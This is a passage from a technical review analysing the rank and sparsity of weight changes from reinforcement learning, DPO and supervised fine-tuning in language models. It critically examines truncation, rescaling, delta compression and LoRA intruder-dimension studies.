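### Whether a real bias lies behind the sparsity

Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding makes deltas look sparse, but they argue that it only amplifies a real bias in where reinforcement learning changes a model. They reason that limited precision cannot be the whole cause, because their training software kept the optimiser's state in fp32. They propose three mechanisms, which they call gates.

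The first is a limit on how far each step can go. On-policy training changes the probabilities of responses the model already writes, so a single step changes the policy only slightly. If the KL divergence between the policies before and after a small step is at most $K$, the length of the step obeys approximately

$$\|\Delta\| \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the lowest curvature along the directions the step can use, and curvature measures how quickly the model's output probabilities change as the weights move. The bound applies to one step and limits its size, not its rank. It is also weak if $\mu$ is close to zero, which seems likely in a model with billions of weights, many of which hardly affect the output.

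The second gate is the pretrained model's geometry. Zhu and colleagues argue that small steps avoid the strongest singular directions of the original weights, because changes in those directions would alter the model's behaviour too much. The third gate is bf16 rounding, which hides the smallest changes.

Their main evidence is that different runs change the same positions. They compared five models trained from the same checkpoint on different data with several reinforcement learning algorithms. In the layer they give figures for, the positions that changed in both runs of a pair made up 55% to 60% of those that changed in either, depending on the kind of matrix. They calculated that chance would give 37% to 47%. Changes were also more common among small weights and less common among "principal weights", the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the original matrix.

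Rounding would produce much of this even if the training had no bias. Small weights need smaller changes to register, so they would visibly change in every run, and different runs would share more changed positions than expected by chance. Training would also appear to avoid large weights, and principal weights tend to be large. A better baseline would use random positions among weights of similar size.

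Zhu and colleagues also rotated the weights in two layers of a model without changing its outputs, then trained it. In the rotated layers, the overlap between the positions that changed and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance, while in the other layers it stayed high. This shows that the starting weights determine which positions change. But rotation also alters which weights are large and which are small, so rounding would produce the same result.

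A training experiment gives better evidence for the second gate, because it doesn't rely on counting changed weights. Zhu and colleagues trained only the most principal half of the weights in one run and only the other half in another. After 320 steps, training the principal half gave an average score of 53.8% on four mathematics tests, compared with 55.4% for the other half and 57.4% for full training. The order was the same after 500 steps. The gap between the halves is small, but it suggests that reinforcement learning depends less on changing the principal weights than the others.

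The apparent sparsity largely disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate. They also cite work in which storing weights in fp32 mostly removed it without improving performance. A real bias is plausible, but the share of unchanged weights is a poor measure of it because it depends on the learning rate and the number format.

Most of the models they examined were trained on verifiable rewards, but two were preference-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with DPO and the other with SimPO, a variant without a reference model. In both, the singular values of the weights had barely changed and the strongest directions had barely rotated. Any small delta leaves the singular values almost unchanged, so this finding doesn't determine the rank of the preference deltas.

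### A DPO run with half the labels swapped

Altaf used DPO to test whether learning a preference affects the spectrum of the weight change. Altaf trained an SFT version of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by an AI model. Training made one pass over the data with $\beta = 0.1$. A control run used the same pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn.

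On about 190 held-out pairs, the DPO model favoured the preferred response 65% of the time, and a second run with a different seed and data sample reached 74%. The control scored 51%, which is about chance. The table gives each rank measure as a percentage of the maximum rank, averaged over all the attention and feed-forward matrices.

| Measure | Real labels (%) | Half swapped (%) | Noise (%) | Pretrained weights (%) |
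|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count at 1% | 96.6 | 96.7 | 99.6 | 97.6 |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.0 | 81.1 | 92.8 | 84.6 |
| 90% energy rank | 53.6 | 53.7 | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| Participation ratio | 29.5 | 30.4 | 75.4 | 53.7 |
| Stable rank | 5.3 | 5.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |

The DPO delta has a stable rank about an eighth of the noise value. Its strongest direction holds 5.8% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% in noise. But the delta from the swapped labels is almost the same on every measure and has the same overall size.

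The deltas from the real run and the swapped control also overlap in their strongest directions. Altaf took the 16 strongest output directions of each matrix's delta and measured the overlap between the spaces they span, where 1 means the spaces are identical. The real run scored 0.27 against the swapped control and 0.28 against the second run with real labels. Two random sets of directions would score no more than about 0.04. In this experiment, then, the concentration comes from something other than the preference.

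The DPO gradient suggests what that something is, because the texts set the direction of each pair's push and the label mainly its sign. Consider one weight matrix early in training, and simplify by assuming plain gradient steps. Its delta is then roughly $\Delta W = c\sum_i s_i D_i$, where $D_i$ is the contribution from pair $i$, $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the label, and $c$ is a constant. If the signs are random and independent, the cross terms between different pairs average to zero:

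$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta W\,\Delta W^{\top}\right] = c^2\sum_i D_iD_i^{\top}$$

The eigenvalues of $\Delta W\,\Delta W^{\top}$ are the squared singular values of the delta, and its eigenvectors are the output directions. Because the labels have dropped out, the texts alone shape both on average. If many responses share a feature, the corresponding direction is strong even when the labels are meaningless. Real labels contribute only to the extent that many pairs push the weights in the same direction.

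The real labels may not have added much in these runs. The average training loss was 0.69 for the first DPO run and 0.70 for the second, about the same as $\log 2$, the loss at which DPO starts. The held-out accuracy shows that the model learned a preference, but only a weak one. Longer or stronger training might make real and swapped labels easier to tell apart.

The control also shares the unswapped half of its labels with the real run, which may explain some of the overlap in directions. Altaf ran the control only once, on one small model. Its stable rank differed from that of the first DPO run by 0.2 percentage points of the maximum, about twice the difference between the two DPO runs but tiny compared with the difference from noise.

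Altaf's other controls lead to a similar conclusion about supervised fine-tuning. With the same number of training tokens, training Qwen on Python code produced a delta with a stable rank of 9.4% of the maximum, close to the values for instructions and Wikipedia. On SmolLM2-360M the values were 2.5% for instructions, 2.0% for Wikipedia and 3.4% for code, so the data had some effect, but instruction tuning fell between the other two. As on Qwen, scrambled Wikipedia text produced the most concentrated delta, at 0.9%.

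The DPO delta had a lower stable rank than the SFT delta in those runs (5.3% against 9.7%), but DPO started from the SFT model and used a quarter of the learning rate and about a third as many steps. The difference therefore does not show that preferences need fewer directions than instructions. The number of steps also affected the code run, which took fewer steps for the same number of tokens because Python files are long. When Altaf matched the number of steps to SFT, the code run's stable rank rose from 9.4% to 11.4%.

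The data had more influence on the directions themselves. On SmolLM2, the strongest directions overlapped by 0.34 to 0.51 between two runs on the same kind of data, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 between runs on different kinds (instructions, Wikipedia and code).

### Deltas in released models

Released models have had far more training than the models in Altaf's small runs, but their DPO stages can still be tiny. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model has a released checkpoint after each training stage, which let Altaf measure the three deltas separately.

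| Stage | Size relative to the weights (%) | Weights unchanged (%) | Threshold count (% of maximum) | Directions above the rounding floor (%) | Stable rank (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.8 | 0.0 | 93.9 | not computed | 8.0 |
| DPO | 0.4 | 38.8 | 90.8 | 13 | 1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 51.6 | 92.2 | 3 | 1.3 |

The rounding floor is the largest singular value that bf16 rounding could produce on its own, according to Altaf's simulation. Write the stored delta as $S = \Delta W + E$, where $E$ is the rounding error. Weyl's inequality then gives

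$$\sigma_i(\Delta W) \ge \sigma_i(S) - \sigma_1(E)$$

If the $i$-th singular value of the stored delta is above the floor, the true delta must have rank at least $i$. For DPO, this gives a rank of at least 13% of the maximum, or about 266 for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix. The true rank may be higher, because weaker real directions may lie below the floor. The true delta of this DPO stage therefore has a much higher rank than a typical adapter, but most of the directions in the 90.8% count could be rounding error.

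The delta's stable rank is 1.2% of the maximum, compared with 33.6% for noise. Altaf interprets this as a few real directions on top of rounding error and draws no conclusion about preference tuning from it. Across all thirteen released pairs Altaf measured, the threshold count was between 91% and 99% of the maximum, while the stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. Some of these pairs included models specialised in code and mathematics, and the instruction-tuned models had no distinctive spectral features compared with them.

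Shiromani also measured the OLMo 2 DPO delta, but found it to be 0.085% of the size of the weights, about a fifth of Altaf's figure, with more of the weights unchanged. Altaf left out the embeddings (the weights that represent each token), which might explain part of the difference, but the rest is unclear. In both measurements, DPO changed the weights far less than SFT did.

A small delta can still have a large effect if it points in the right direction. Shiromani measured this with a quantity called leverage. Put all the weight changes into one long list $\Delta$, and let $d$ be the number of weights. For small changes, the KL divergence between the new and old models' next-token probabilities is about $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix, a measure of how sensitive those probabilities are to each combination of weights. Leverage compares the delta with random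 changes of the same size:

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta\,/\,\|\Delta\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(F)/d}$$

The denominator is the average over random directions, so a random delta has a leverage of about 1. SFT deltas had a leverage of about 5. The OLMo 2 DPO delta had a leverage of 1,452, and DPO deltas from larger models ranged from 378 for Zephyr to 22,570 for Tülu 3. Because the divergence grows with the square of the distance, a random change would have to be about 38 times as large as the OLMo 2 DPO delta to shift the model's predictions as much.

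Shiromani then kept the size and position of every change but randomised its sign. The OLMo 2 DPO delta moved the model's predictions 1,012 times as much as these scrambled versions did. The effect of DPO therefore depends far more on how the changes combine than on which weights change. Rounding a re-run of the OLMo 2 recipe to bf16 altered the delta's leverage by only 3%, although the rounding reset almost half of the weights to their starting values.

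A rank-1 delta and a full-rank delta can have the same leverage, so leverage does not measure rank. It also does not measure how strongly a model learned its preferences. At the same distance from the OLMo 2 SFT checkpoint, the released DPO recipe had about five times the leverage of a plain DPO recipe. Shiromani traced most of the gap to a larger batch size combined with a loss that adjusts for response length.

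Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, surveyed 42 transitions between checkpoints, of which 29 were single training stages and the rest ran from the base model to a later checkpoint. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and came from eight families. Qi and colleagues wrote each delta in terms of the singular directions of the pretrained matrix, $W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$:

$$P = U^{\top}\,\Delta W\,V$$

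The diagonal entries of $P$ strengthen or weaken the links that the pretrained matrix already makes between its input and output directions. The off-diagonal entries link each input direction to other output directions. If the matrix is not square, part of the delta can also fall outside these directions.

In every transition, the list of singular values after training was almost exactly proportional to the list before it, with a cosine similarity above 0.9999. These are again singular values of the weights, so they provide little information about the delta. The more interesting test was to remove the diagonal part of the change and re-evaluate the model on five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 transitions where training had clearly improved the score, the edited model scored within 4.3 points of the unedited one.

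This supports the claim that post-training works mainly by connecting existing directions in new ways. But the diagonal holds only $n$ of the $n^2$ entries of $P$ in a square matrix, so it would contain 0.05% of the energy of a random delta with $n = 2{,}048$, and removing it would usually be harmless. This makes the exception more surprising. In a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, removing the diagonal lowered the score by 20.3 points, and the model kept reconsidering its answers without finishing.

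The survey includes DPO stages, but its tests measure mathematics, so it can't show which part of a delta encodes a preference. Qi and colleagues left the Zephyr DPO stage out of their count of 25 because it didn't improve the mathematics score.

### Why training leaves a long tail

A batch of 16 preference pairs with 100 tokens in each response sums 3,200 rank-1 token gradients, easily enough for an 896 by 896 matrix, so we should expect the weight change to have full rank. The division of its energy between a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones still needs explaining.

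Suppose every step contains the same useful direction, with strength 1, plus fresh random noise whose strongest direction has strength 10. The useful parts add up in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise partly cancels and grows only with its square root. After 100 steps both have reached a strength of about 100. After 10,000 steps the useful direction has reached 10,000 and the noise about 1,000. The useful direction now dominates, but the noise is also larger than before and still spreads over every direction.

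Altaf suggests a related explanation for the strong directions but did not test it. Earlier work found that gradient descent moves mostly within a small subspace and that the gradients of weight matrices are close to low rank, so a sum of gradients could also have a few dominant directions.

The size of Altaf's deltas suggests that much of the movement during training cancelled out. If every Adam step had the size of the learning rate and a random sign, the typical distance a weight moved would be the square root of the summed squares of the learning rates. For the DPO run, which had about 570 steps and a peak rate of 0.000005, this comes to about 0.00007, assuming the same cosine schedule as in the other runs. The actual delta also works out to 0.00007 per weight. Steps that all went the same way would have moved each weight about 20 times as far. For the SFT run, the same calculation gives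 0.00053, and the actual value was 0.00055.

This estimate is rough, and a distance cannot prove that the steps were random. But random steps would explain why real and swapped labels produced deltas of the same size, and they are consistent with a training loss that hardly moved from its starting value. The steps cannot have been independent random noise in every weight, because the stable rank would then have been close to 43.6% of the maximum instead of 5.3%. Text features that recur across many pairs could give the steps shared directions, as in the calculation with random labels.

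Adam may also thicken the tail by rescaling each weight's step separately. On its first step, it divides every entry of the gradient by that entry's own size, which leaves only the sign. An invented example shows the effect on rank. Take the entries $a_i - b_j$ with $a = (1, 2, 3)$ and $b = (0.5, 1.5, 2.5)$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & -0.5 & -1.5\\ 1.5 & 0.5 & -0.5\\ 2.5 & 1.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1 & -1\\ 1 & 1 & -1\\ 1 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

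The matrix on the left has rank 2 because it is the sum of two rank-1 matrices, one that depends only on the row and one only on the column. The sign pattern on the right has rank 3. The same construction works at any size, so a rank-2 gradient for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix could produce a step of rank 4,096.

Taking signs would not change the rank of a single rank-1 gradient, because the sign of a product is the product of the signs. The rank can therefore rise only when the gradient sums over at least two tokens, as it does in every real batch. Later steps divide by a running average of past gradient sizes instead of the current one, so the change is less extreme, but weights with small gradients still take larger steps than under plain gradient descent. Repeating a DPO run with plain gradient descent would show how much of the tail comes from Adam. Altaf mentions that comparing deltas from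 other optimisers could be more informative.

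## Reducing a finished delta to a few directions

When a delta has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, one can keep the strong directions, discard the tail and test whether the model still behaves as trained. In reinforcement learning for mathematics, keeping one direction per matrix reportedly preserves almost all of the improvement. That result depends on scaling the remaining direction to several times its trained strength, and the method has worked less well in tests of other abilities and of chat models.

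### How truncation works

Truncation starts from the finished delta of each matrix.

1. Order its singular directions from strongest to weakest, $\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$.
2. Keep the first $k$ terms and call the result $\Delta W_k$.
3. Optionally, multiply $\Delta W_k$ by a constant.
4. Add the result to the weights from before the training stage and test the model.

A "rank-1" model in this sense keeps one direction in each matrix, not one overall, so its delta has as many parameters as a rank-1 adapter.

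No other matrix of rank $k$ is closer to $\Delta W$ than $\Delta W_k$, if distance means the sum of squared differences between entries. But the nearest weights need not give the nearest behaviour. For an input $x$, the squared error in the matrix's output is

$$\|(\Delta W - \Delta W_k)\,x\|^2 = \sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2\,(v_i^{\top}x)^2$$

The energy share does not depend on the inputs. A discarded direction with a singular value of 0.1 causes as much error as one with a singular value of 1 if the inputs are ten times as large along the first.

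### One direction in reinforcement learning

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, truncated the deltas of models trained with PPO, GRPO, DAPO and similar algorithms, mostly on mathematics. They report that keeping only the strongest direction of each matrix recovers over 99% of the gains. It is unclear how many models and algorithms they tested. The abstract gives eight models and seven algorithms, the introduction gives 13 and ten, and the experiments section describes eight models and five reinforcement learning algorithms, plus supervised fine-tuning and distillation.

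The 99% is a relative accuracy, the truncated model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's, rather than a share of the gain from training. If training raises a score from 60% to 80% and the truncated model gets 79.2%, the relative accuracy is 99% but the share of the gain is 96%. A model that started well can have a high relative accuracy even if it keeps little of the gain. In one DAPO run, Qwen3-8B scored 62.3% on MATH-500 after 5% of its training and 81.0% at the end, so the early checkpoint already had a relative accuracy of 77%.

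A poker experiment avoids this problem because almost all of the model's final win rate came from training. Cai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by having it play Kuhn poker, a simplified form of the game, against itself. Its win rate against a Gemini model rose from 3% early in training to 65% at the end. With the weight change truncated to one direction per matrix, the final model won 62% of its games, so the strongest directions recovered about 95% of the gain.

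### What the rescaling does

These results all include the optional rescaling. Cai and colleagues multiply the top direction by

$$c = \frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|\Delta W_1\|}$$

to restore the size of the original update. They call this size the "L2 norm", which is ambiguous for a matrix. If it means the largest singular value, the numerator and denominator are equal and $c$ is always 1. They presumably mean the Frobenius norm, the square root of the total energy, which *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* specifies for the same procedure. Then $c$ is the square root of the stable rank. For the worked example with one singular value of 10 and 999 of 1, it is 3.3.

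In the DAPO delta, the top direction held 19.3% of the norm on average, or about 3.7% of the energy. Rescaling therefore made it about five times as strong. Without rescaling, it would be too weak to have an effect, according to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*.

The rescaled matrix is a poor approximation of the delta. Set the norm of $\Delta W$ to 1 and let $s$ be the top direction's share of it. Then

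$$\|\Delta W - c\,\Delta W_1\|^2 = 2(1-s)$$

At $s = 0.193$ this is 1.61. Discarding the whole delta would give an error of 1, so the rescaled rank-1 model is further from the trained weights than the starting model is. Its good scores show that moving the weights in the top direction is useful, but not that the rest of the delta was negligible.

The top direction need not have produced most of the original improvement either. For a small delta, the change in the score is roughly a sum of contributions from the separate directions:

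$$\Delta\,\text{score} \approx \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i^{\top}G\,v_i$$

$G$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the weight matrix. Suppose the top direction contributed 19.3% of the improvement and the tail contributed the rest. Making the top direction 5.2 times as strong would then recover the full improvement without the tail. This is only a rough guide, because real scores level off as the change grows. Still, it suggests that "rank-1 dominance", Cai and colleagues' name for their finding, is too strong.

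Two of their other experiments fit this reading. Several of the next-strongest directions also improved reasoning substantially on their own, though less than the first. When the team varied the strength of the top direction, accuracy rose quickly and peaked when that direction's norm was about 0.7 of the full update's norm. At the average share from the DAPO delta, plain truncation would leave it at about 0.19 of the full norm.

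The behaviour may also be simple enough for one direction to produce. When the base model continued from the first 20 tokens of the truncated model's answers, it performed almost as well as the fully trained model. Those openings often included words such as "Alright", which the base model would not have chosen. If a better opening produces much of the gain, the weight update needs to change little about the model's behaviour.

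Cai and colleagues also use truncation to shorten training. They fit a straight line between the top direction at early checkpoints and accuracy on MATH-500, then extrapolate to the accuracy of the finished model. Starting 40% of the way through a DAPO run, this raised the average over six benchmarks from 46.3% to 53.3%, compared with 53.4% after full training. However, the fit uses test scores from MATH-500, which is one of those six benchmarks. The results tables also omit the obvious control of enlarging the entire early delta without truncating it.

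### Supervised fine-tuning, distillation and DPO

Truncation worked much less well after other kinds of training. The table gives relative accuracy on MATH-500 for different shares of the directions kept.

| Training | Average norm of the delta | Top direction's share of the norm (%) | One direction (%) | Top 10% of directions (%) | Top 90% of directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.01 | 19.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
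| DPO on mathematics | 0.79 | 11.4 | 62.3 | 74.5 | 93.3 |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | 10.5 | 56.4 | 71.5 | 89.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 46.8 |
| Distillation on a teacher's answers | 21.24 | 12.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 23.3 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning characteristically produces concentrated updates, especially when the model trains on its own samples and is constrained to stay near its starting point. But they classify distillation on the model's own answers as meeting both conditions and DPO as meeting only one, and distillation did worse than DPO.

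The delta's norm predicts the results better than the top direction's share does. Relative accuracy falls at every step as the norm grows. The top direction's share is a poor predictor, since distillation on a teacher's answers had a more concentrated delta than DPO and still did worst.

A relative accuracy of 2.5% means the edited model could hardly solve anything, which is worse than just losing the gains from supervised fine-tuning. The same base model scored 62.3% after only 5% of its DAPO training. Rescaling is a likely cause, because it puts a norm of 10.75, about a thousand times that of the DAPO delta, into a single direction of each matrix. Truncation without rescaling might have left the model close to where it started.

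However, rescaling can't explain the last column. The weakest tenth of the directions should hold at most a few per cent of the energy, so the rescaling constant is almost 1 and the edited delta is nearly the same as the original. Supervised fine-tuning still loses half its accuracy, so either those weak directions were critical or the edit changed something else. The DAPO row is exactly 100% throughout, although truncated DAPO models sometimes beat the full one, so the table may cap its values.

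The DPO row does test truncation on a preference-trained delta, but the preferences concerned steps in mathematical solutions, and the test was also mathematics. The table doesn't give the starting model's accuracy, so 62.3% could be a partial recovery or a drop below the starting point.

### Side effects on other abilities

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* applied the same rescaled truncation to five released models and tested them on skills outside mathematics. IF-Eval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, MMLU and MMLU-Pro test knowledge, and SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions about safety. Each cell gives the scores before and after truncation.

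| Model | IF-Eval | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 → 74.6 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 52.9 → 49.6 | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 → 31.6 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 60.1 → 57.2 | 82.3 → 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 → 46.7 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 68.3 → 64.5 | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 → 55.0 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 62.4 → 58.9 | 54.9 → 51.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 60.9 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 67.8 | 35.4 → 41.9 | 45.2 → 66.1 |

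The four Qwen-based models scored lower in 15 of 16 comparisons, the exception being Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math on IF-Eval. Most of the drops are only 3 or 4 points, and each score has a stated error of 1 or 2 points, but the drops are too consistent to be chance.

The study infers that the tail preserves general abilities. (One sentence in its conclusion says the top direction does this, but that contradicts the table and is presumably a slip.) But the starting models already had most of these abilities, so the tail can't be where the knowledge is stored. The tail might offset side effects of the top direction, or the top direction might do damage only when rescaled.

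A comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting point for Qwen2.5-7B-R1, supports the second explanation. The study lists the Instruct model at 78.7 on IF-Eval, 74.6 on MMLU and 78.3 on SafetyBench, and the truncated model scores lower on all three. Discarding the whole delta would therefore have been better for these skills than keeping its strongest directions. Repeating the test without rescaling would show how much of the harm comes from the extra strength.

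The Llama model, which improved on everything except IF-Eval, had two supervised stages as well as GRPO. The study suggests that truncation reversed some of the forgetting those stages had caused. This is plausible, because removing most of a harmful change should move the model back towards its starting point. The result seems at odds with the collapse of the supervised deltas in the tests by Cai and colleagues, though a damaged model can answer multiple-choice questions more easily than it can complete long calculations.

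In a second experiment, the study truncated the delta during training, replacing the accumulated delta with its rescaled top direction every ten steps of GRPO. Training reward ended well below that of ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on new problems was only slightly lower. The study takes this as evidence that the tail mostly overfits the training reward. However, safety scores again fell clearly, so the tail's contribution depended on what was measured.

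The top direction of a full delta may not be what a rank-1 adapter learns. The study reports a cosine similarity near zero between the two, but its printed formula multiplies the matrices entry by entry and takes the norm of the result. That formula would typically give less than 0.001 even for two identical rank-1 matrices of size 4096 by 4096, so the near-zero value is not evidence that the two differ. The angles reported separately are more informative, and they show that the adapters aligned better with the top direction's outputs than with its inputs.

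### Shrinking the tail or the whole delta

Altaf tested gentler edits on the delta between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-0.6B. One, called Timber, uses the entropy effective rank to set how many of the strongest directions to keep, and multiplies the rest by a factor such as 0.2. Its inventors had reported that this improves instruction-tuned models.

The entropy measure is high for almost any delta, so the cutoff is also high. On this model, Timber left 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy unchanged. Altaf found no measurable effect on GSM8K (0.0 points, 95% interval −0.8 to 0.8). On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the change was 0.9 points (−2.1 to 4.0). Timber's inventors had reported a gain of 5.1 points on that test. Altaf used different evaluation settings, and a smaller gain remains possible.

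With the cutoff set at the stable rank instead, the tail held 59% of the energy. Removing the whole tail, without rescaling, lowered the score on the first 300 GSM8K problems by 4.2 points. The score fell even though this truncation was much milder than keeping one direction, because the average stable rank of this delta is 12% of the maximum.

Halving that same tail did no harm. Multiplying the entire delta by about 0.75, which shrank it by the same amount, raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.4 points (2.4 to 4.5). The benefit therefore came from shrinking the delta, and choosing which directions to shrink added nothing. On GPQA-Diamond, a similar uniform reduction lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, although the interval just included zero, so shrinking a delta is not a general improvement.

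Any truncation experiment therefore needs two controls: the original model, and the whole delta scaled to the same size as the truncated one. Without the second, the effect of a change in the delta's strength can be mistaken for an effect of removing directions. These tests cover one small model without its extended reasoning mode, but the scaled control takes little enough compute to run on any model.

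### Truncation in chat models

Earlier work on delta compression tried truncation as a way to save memory. A company that serves many fine-tuned versions of one model can store the base model once and a small delta for each version. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared plain truncation with a method that keeps only the sign of each entry in the delta, which takes one bit per weight, plus one number per matrix for the scale.

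The main text describes the comparison as a test on Vicuna-7B, but the results table lists Llama-2-7B Chat, and the baseline scores match that model's. This matters because Llama-2 Chat's training included RLHF. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Version | TruthfulQA (%) | GSM8K (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, before fine-tuning | 39.0 | 13.6 | not reported |
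| Llama-2-7B Chat | 45.3 | 22.7 | 6.56 |
| Delta truncated to rank 16 | 42.6 | 7.1 | 4.73 |
| Delta truncated to rank 128 | 43.9 | 17.8 | 5.68 |
| One bit per weight | 41.1 | 18.3 | 6.31 |

Even keeping 128 directions per matrix lowered the MT-Bench score by almost a point, and keeping 16 left the model worse at mathematics than before fine-tuning. But truncation kept more of the improvement on TruthfulQA than the one-bit delta did. A short round of further training raised the one-bit version to 6.47 on MT-Bench and the rank-128 version to 5.85.

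For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a rank-128 approximation at 16 bits per number takes exactly as much storage as one bit per weight. The one-bit delta uses that storage to approximate every direction coarsely. If the entries are normally distributed, their signs alone capture $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the energy.

Ping, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-CoMe*, looked for the best trade-off between precision and the number of directions stored. On GSM8K, storing a few directions at 16 bits gave a score of 43.3%. Using 3 bits fit more than five times as many directions in the same space and raised the score to 51.8%. The best scheme scored 53.6% by storing the two strongest directions at 8 bits and weaker ones at 3 and then 2 bits. Extra precision helped for the strongest directions, but keeping many weak ones also improved the score.

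Across eight tasks, the uncompressed models averaged 53.5%, a mixed-precision delta 53.2%, the one-bit delta 49.3% and truncation 47.8%. The tasks included mathematics, code, questions about images, and truthfulness and safety tests of Llama-2 Chat, so the average doesn't show how much of the loss was in safety.

These are old models. The results also don't directly contradict the one-direction finding, because Liu and colleagues truncated the delta without rescaling it. In addition, their delta combines supervised fine-tuning with RLHF. If its stages resemble those of OLMo 2, where the supervised delta was more than 20 times as large as the DPO delta, most of what they truncated came from supervised fine-tuning.

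The strongest claims for truncation therefore rest on mathematics scores. The DPO delta tested by Cai and colleagues comes from a preference stage alone, but it was scored only on mathematics. The Llama-2 Chat delta has a conversational score, but it also includes changes from training other than RLHF. A direct test would truncate the delta from a single DPO or RLHF stage, with and without rescaling, and measure held-out preference accuracy, win rates and refusals of harmful requests.

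## Whether equal scores mean equal models, and low rank means shallow alignment

A truncated model can keep its mathematics score and still get worse at following instructions, so one equal score doesn't make two models equivalent. The same caution applies to adapters, because most of the evidence that they match full fine-tuning comes from scores on the task they were trained on. Low rank also doesn't show that alignment is shallow, although people often infer that if a few directions are enough to align a model, alignment can't have changed it much.

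### New dominant directions in adapter-trained weights

Two models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly may disagree on as many as 40 of them, and they may differ even more outside the test. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for such differences in the weights. They compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after training. A singular vector $y_j$ of the trained matrix is an "intruder dimension" if it resembles none of the original singular vectors $x_i$:

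$$\max_i |\cos(y_j, x_i)| < \epsilon$$

When the original vectors span the whole space, $y_j$ is a combination of them but can still have a small cosine with each. For example, an equal mixture of 4,096 orthogonal directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them.

The team examined the ten strongest singular vectors of every matrix. Its Llama-2-7B models came from Biderman and colleagues, who had trained them on code and mathematics. Adapters of ranks up to 256 had intruders, while fully fine-tuned models almost never did. A rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics also had none, so training with $B$ and $A$ does not always produce intruders.

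The team also trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, full fine-tuning scored 87.5%, a rank-8 adapter 87.0% and a rank-1 adapter 86.8%. Despite these similar scores, full fine-tuning caused more forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on a sample of pretraining text. At high learning rates, however, rank-8 adapters caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

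In that learning-rate sweep, the number of intruders correlated strongly with forgetting (a rank correlation of 0.97) but had no significant relation to test accuracy. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was 0.59. These correlations are weak evidence of causation, because higher learning rates and longer training could increase both intruders and forgetting.

The scaling constant $\alpha$ also mattered. With $\alpha$ fixed at 8, adapters of every rank had intruders and caused more forgetting than adapters with $\alpha = 2r$ and similar accuracy. Thinking Machines also fixed $\alpha$, at 32, so its high-rank adapters are worth checking for intruders.

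### When an intruder appears

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an adapter must be to create an intruder. The idea is the same as for a real direction hidden in a noise matrix: a weak addition blends into the existing directions, while a strong one stands out. If the new direction is random relative to the old ones, the threshold depends only on the pretrained singular values $\sigma_i$:

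$$\bar\theta = D(z_0)^{-1/2}, \qquad D(z) = \varphi(z)\left[c\,\varphi(z) + \frac{1-c}{z}\right], \qquad \varphi(z) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{z}{z^2-\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $p$ is the number of singular values, $c$ is the matrix's shorter side divided by its longer side, and $z_0$ is a point just above the largest singular value. An intruder should appear once the largest singular value of the adapter's change exceeds $\bar\theta$.

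To test this, Xie and Alanwar scaled 18 trained adapters up and down and recorded when the first intruder appeared in each matrix. The prediction was within a factor of two in 82% of cases, but guessing each adapter's median threshold for all its matrices did about as well, at 83%. However, that guess requires running the scans first, and it can't show which matrices are most at risk. The formula separated matrices with and without intruders fairly well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

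The frequency of intruders depended heavily on the base model. Among rank-256 adapters at their trained strength, intruders appeared in none of the adapted matrices of OLMo 2, 8% to 17% of those in Qwen and Llama, and 91% of those in Mistral.

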